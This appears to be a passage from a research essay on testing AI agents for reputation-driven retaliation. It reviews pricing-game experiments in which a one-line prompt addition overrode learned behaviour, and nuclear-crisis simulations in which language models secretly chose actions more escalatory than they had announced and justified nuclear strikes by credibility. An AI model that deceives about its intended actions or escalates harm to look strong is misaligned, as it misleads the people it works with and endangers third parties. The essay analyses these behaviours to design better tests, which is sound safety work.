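The designer should first run all four conditions with the agent's weights frozen. A small network that has never received names as input may respond to them arbitrarily, so it helps to include random, meaningless names in training. Language models can read a name or a note immediately, and even a trivial addition to the prompt can override what they learned. Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of 19 trained agents. Sixteen opened at exactly that price in at least 97% of games, and twelve then charged it in at least 90% of all rounds instead of the price they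 had learned. A note such as "this partner backed down last time" could plausibly affect how an agent handles a dispute just as strongly.

In the second stage, the agent continues learning with names and memory restored, and the designer repeats the replay test at intervals. This stage is needed because masking removes the reward for building a reputation only while the mask is in place. The designer can compare how long the agent takes to start fighting for show with how long an agent trained with names from the start takes. If the times are about the same, anonymous training has given no lasting protection.

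Fight counts and scores aren't enough to monitor this stage either. Tran and Yu took an agent that had learned to match price cuts and trained it against itself for 50 more rounds of updates. Its price in ordinary play didn't change, but when one copy cut its price, the other's response now faded, and a cut that had previously lost 0.18 gained 0.08. The agent's tendency to retaliate had weakened, and it could presumably also strengthen without any visible change in ordinary play.

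### Models that already think about looking weak

Agents that start from random weights have to discover reputation by trial and error, whereas language models are trained on text that describes it. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model could see how closely its opponent's recent actions had matched the opponent's announcements.

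The models often reasoned about credibility. When its opponent moved nuclear weapons forward, one Claude player wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and chose multiple nuclear strikes. Claude also seems to have used its reputation for reliability. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at higher levels it went further than announced in 60–70% of cases. No model chose any of the eight concession options in any game.

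Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict instead of preventing it, and points to the games in which each model played itself:

| Pair | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Payne describes the Claude pair as having the highest mutual credibility, and says that it reached nuclear use by turn 4. But the table doesn't support a general link between credibility and escalation. The pair with low credibility made a nuclear move sooner, and the GPT-5.2 pair, which also had high credibility, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The table still lists the GPT-5.2 pair at turn 6, so the column probably counts threats as well as attacks. Each pair played only one game, and the three games used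 different scenarios.

The prompts also supplied much of the motive for protecting a reputation. One scenario told leaders that regional partners were watching and that "appearing weak or indecisive will trigger a cascade of defections". Those partners existed only in the text, so no third party responded to what the leaders did, and no later game rewarded a leader for standing firm. The study therefore shows that models readily use reputation to justify escalation when a prompt raises it, but not that they would do so unprompted or that it would benefit them.

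Standing firm didn't clearly intimidate opponents within the games either. Of 285 explicit threats, 77 were followed by de-escalation. Claude made 34 of the threats and GPT-5.2 made 241. Payne judges that Claude backed up its threats more reliably, but the two models' success rates were almost the same, at 29% for Claude and 27% for GPT-5.2.

Payne didn't train any of the models, so the results can't show whether reinforcement learning creates, strengthens or removes this tendency. In Tran and Yu's experiment, small models didn't learn to wage costly price wars because they hardly ever tried them. A model that already escalates to look strong would try such fights from the start, and training could reinforce them wherever partners backed down. This risk is an inference from two very different experiments, and newer models may behave differently from the ones Payne tested.

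Tests of whether a model seeks a reputation should measure its behaviour, not just what it writes about its reputation. In Tran and Yu's pricing games, which involved no training, some open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46% of its responses and did retaliate.

A designer can check for this tendency before any multi-agent training. One way is to run a crisis like Payne's from the same saved state with and without the sentences about watching allies, and compare how often the model escalates. Jung and colleagues' comparison of public and anonymous choices does something similar for cooperation. The results also give later tests a baseline. If an observer makes the trained agent 6 percentage points more likely to fight, the training may have created the problem, if the effect was 0 beforehand, or removed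 most of it, if the effect was 20 points.

Payne's results are also a reason to vary the deadline in these tests. GPT-5.2 typically escalated no further than deploying nuclear weapons forward in games without a deadline, but went as far as threatening cities in games with one. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not be the only cause. But a model that seems restrained in open-ended games could still escalate when it is about to lose. That escalation would have nothing to do with reputation, because the model would have no later opponent to impress.
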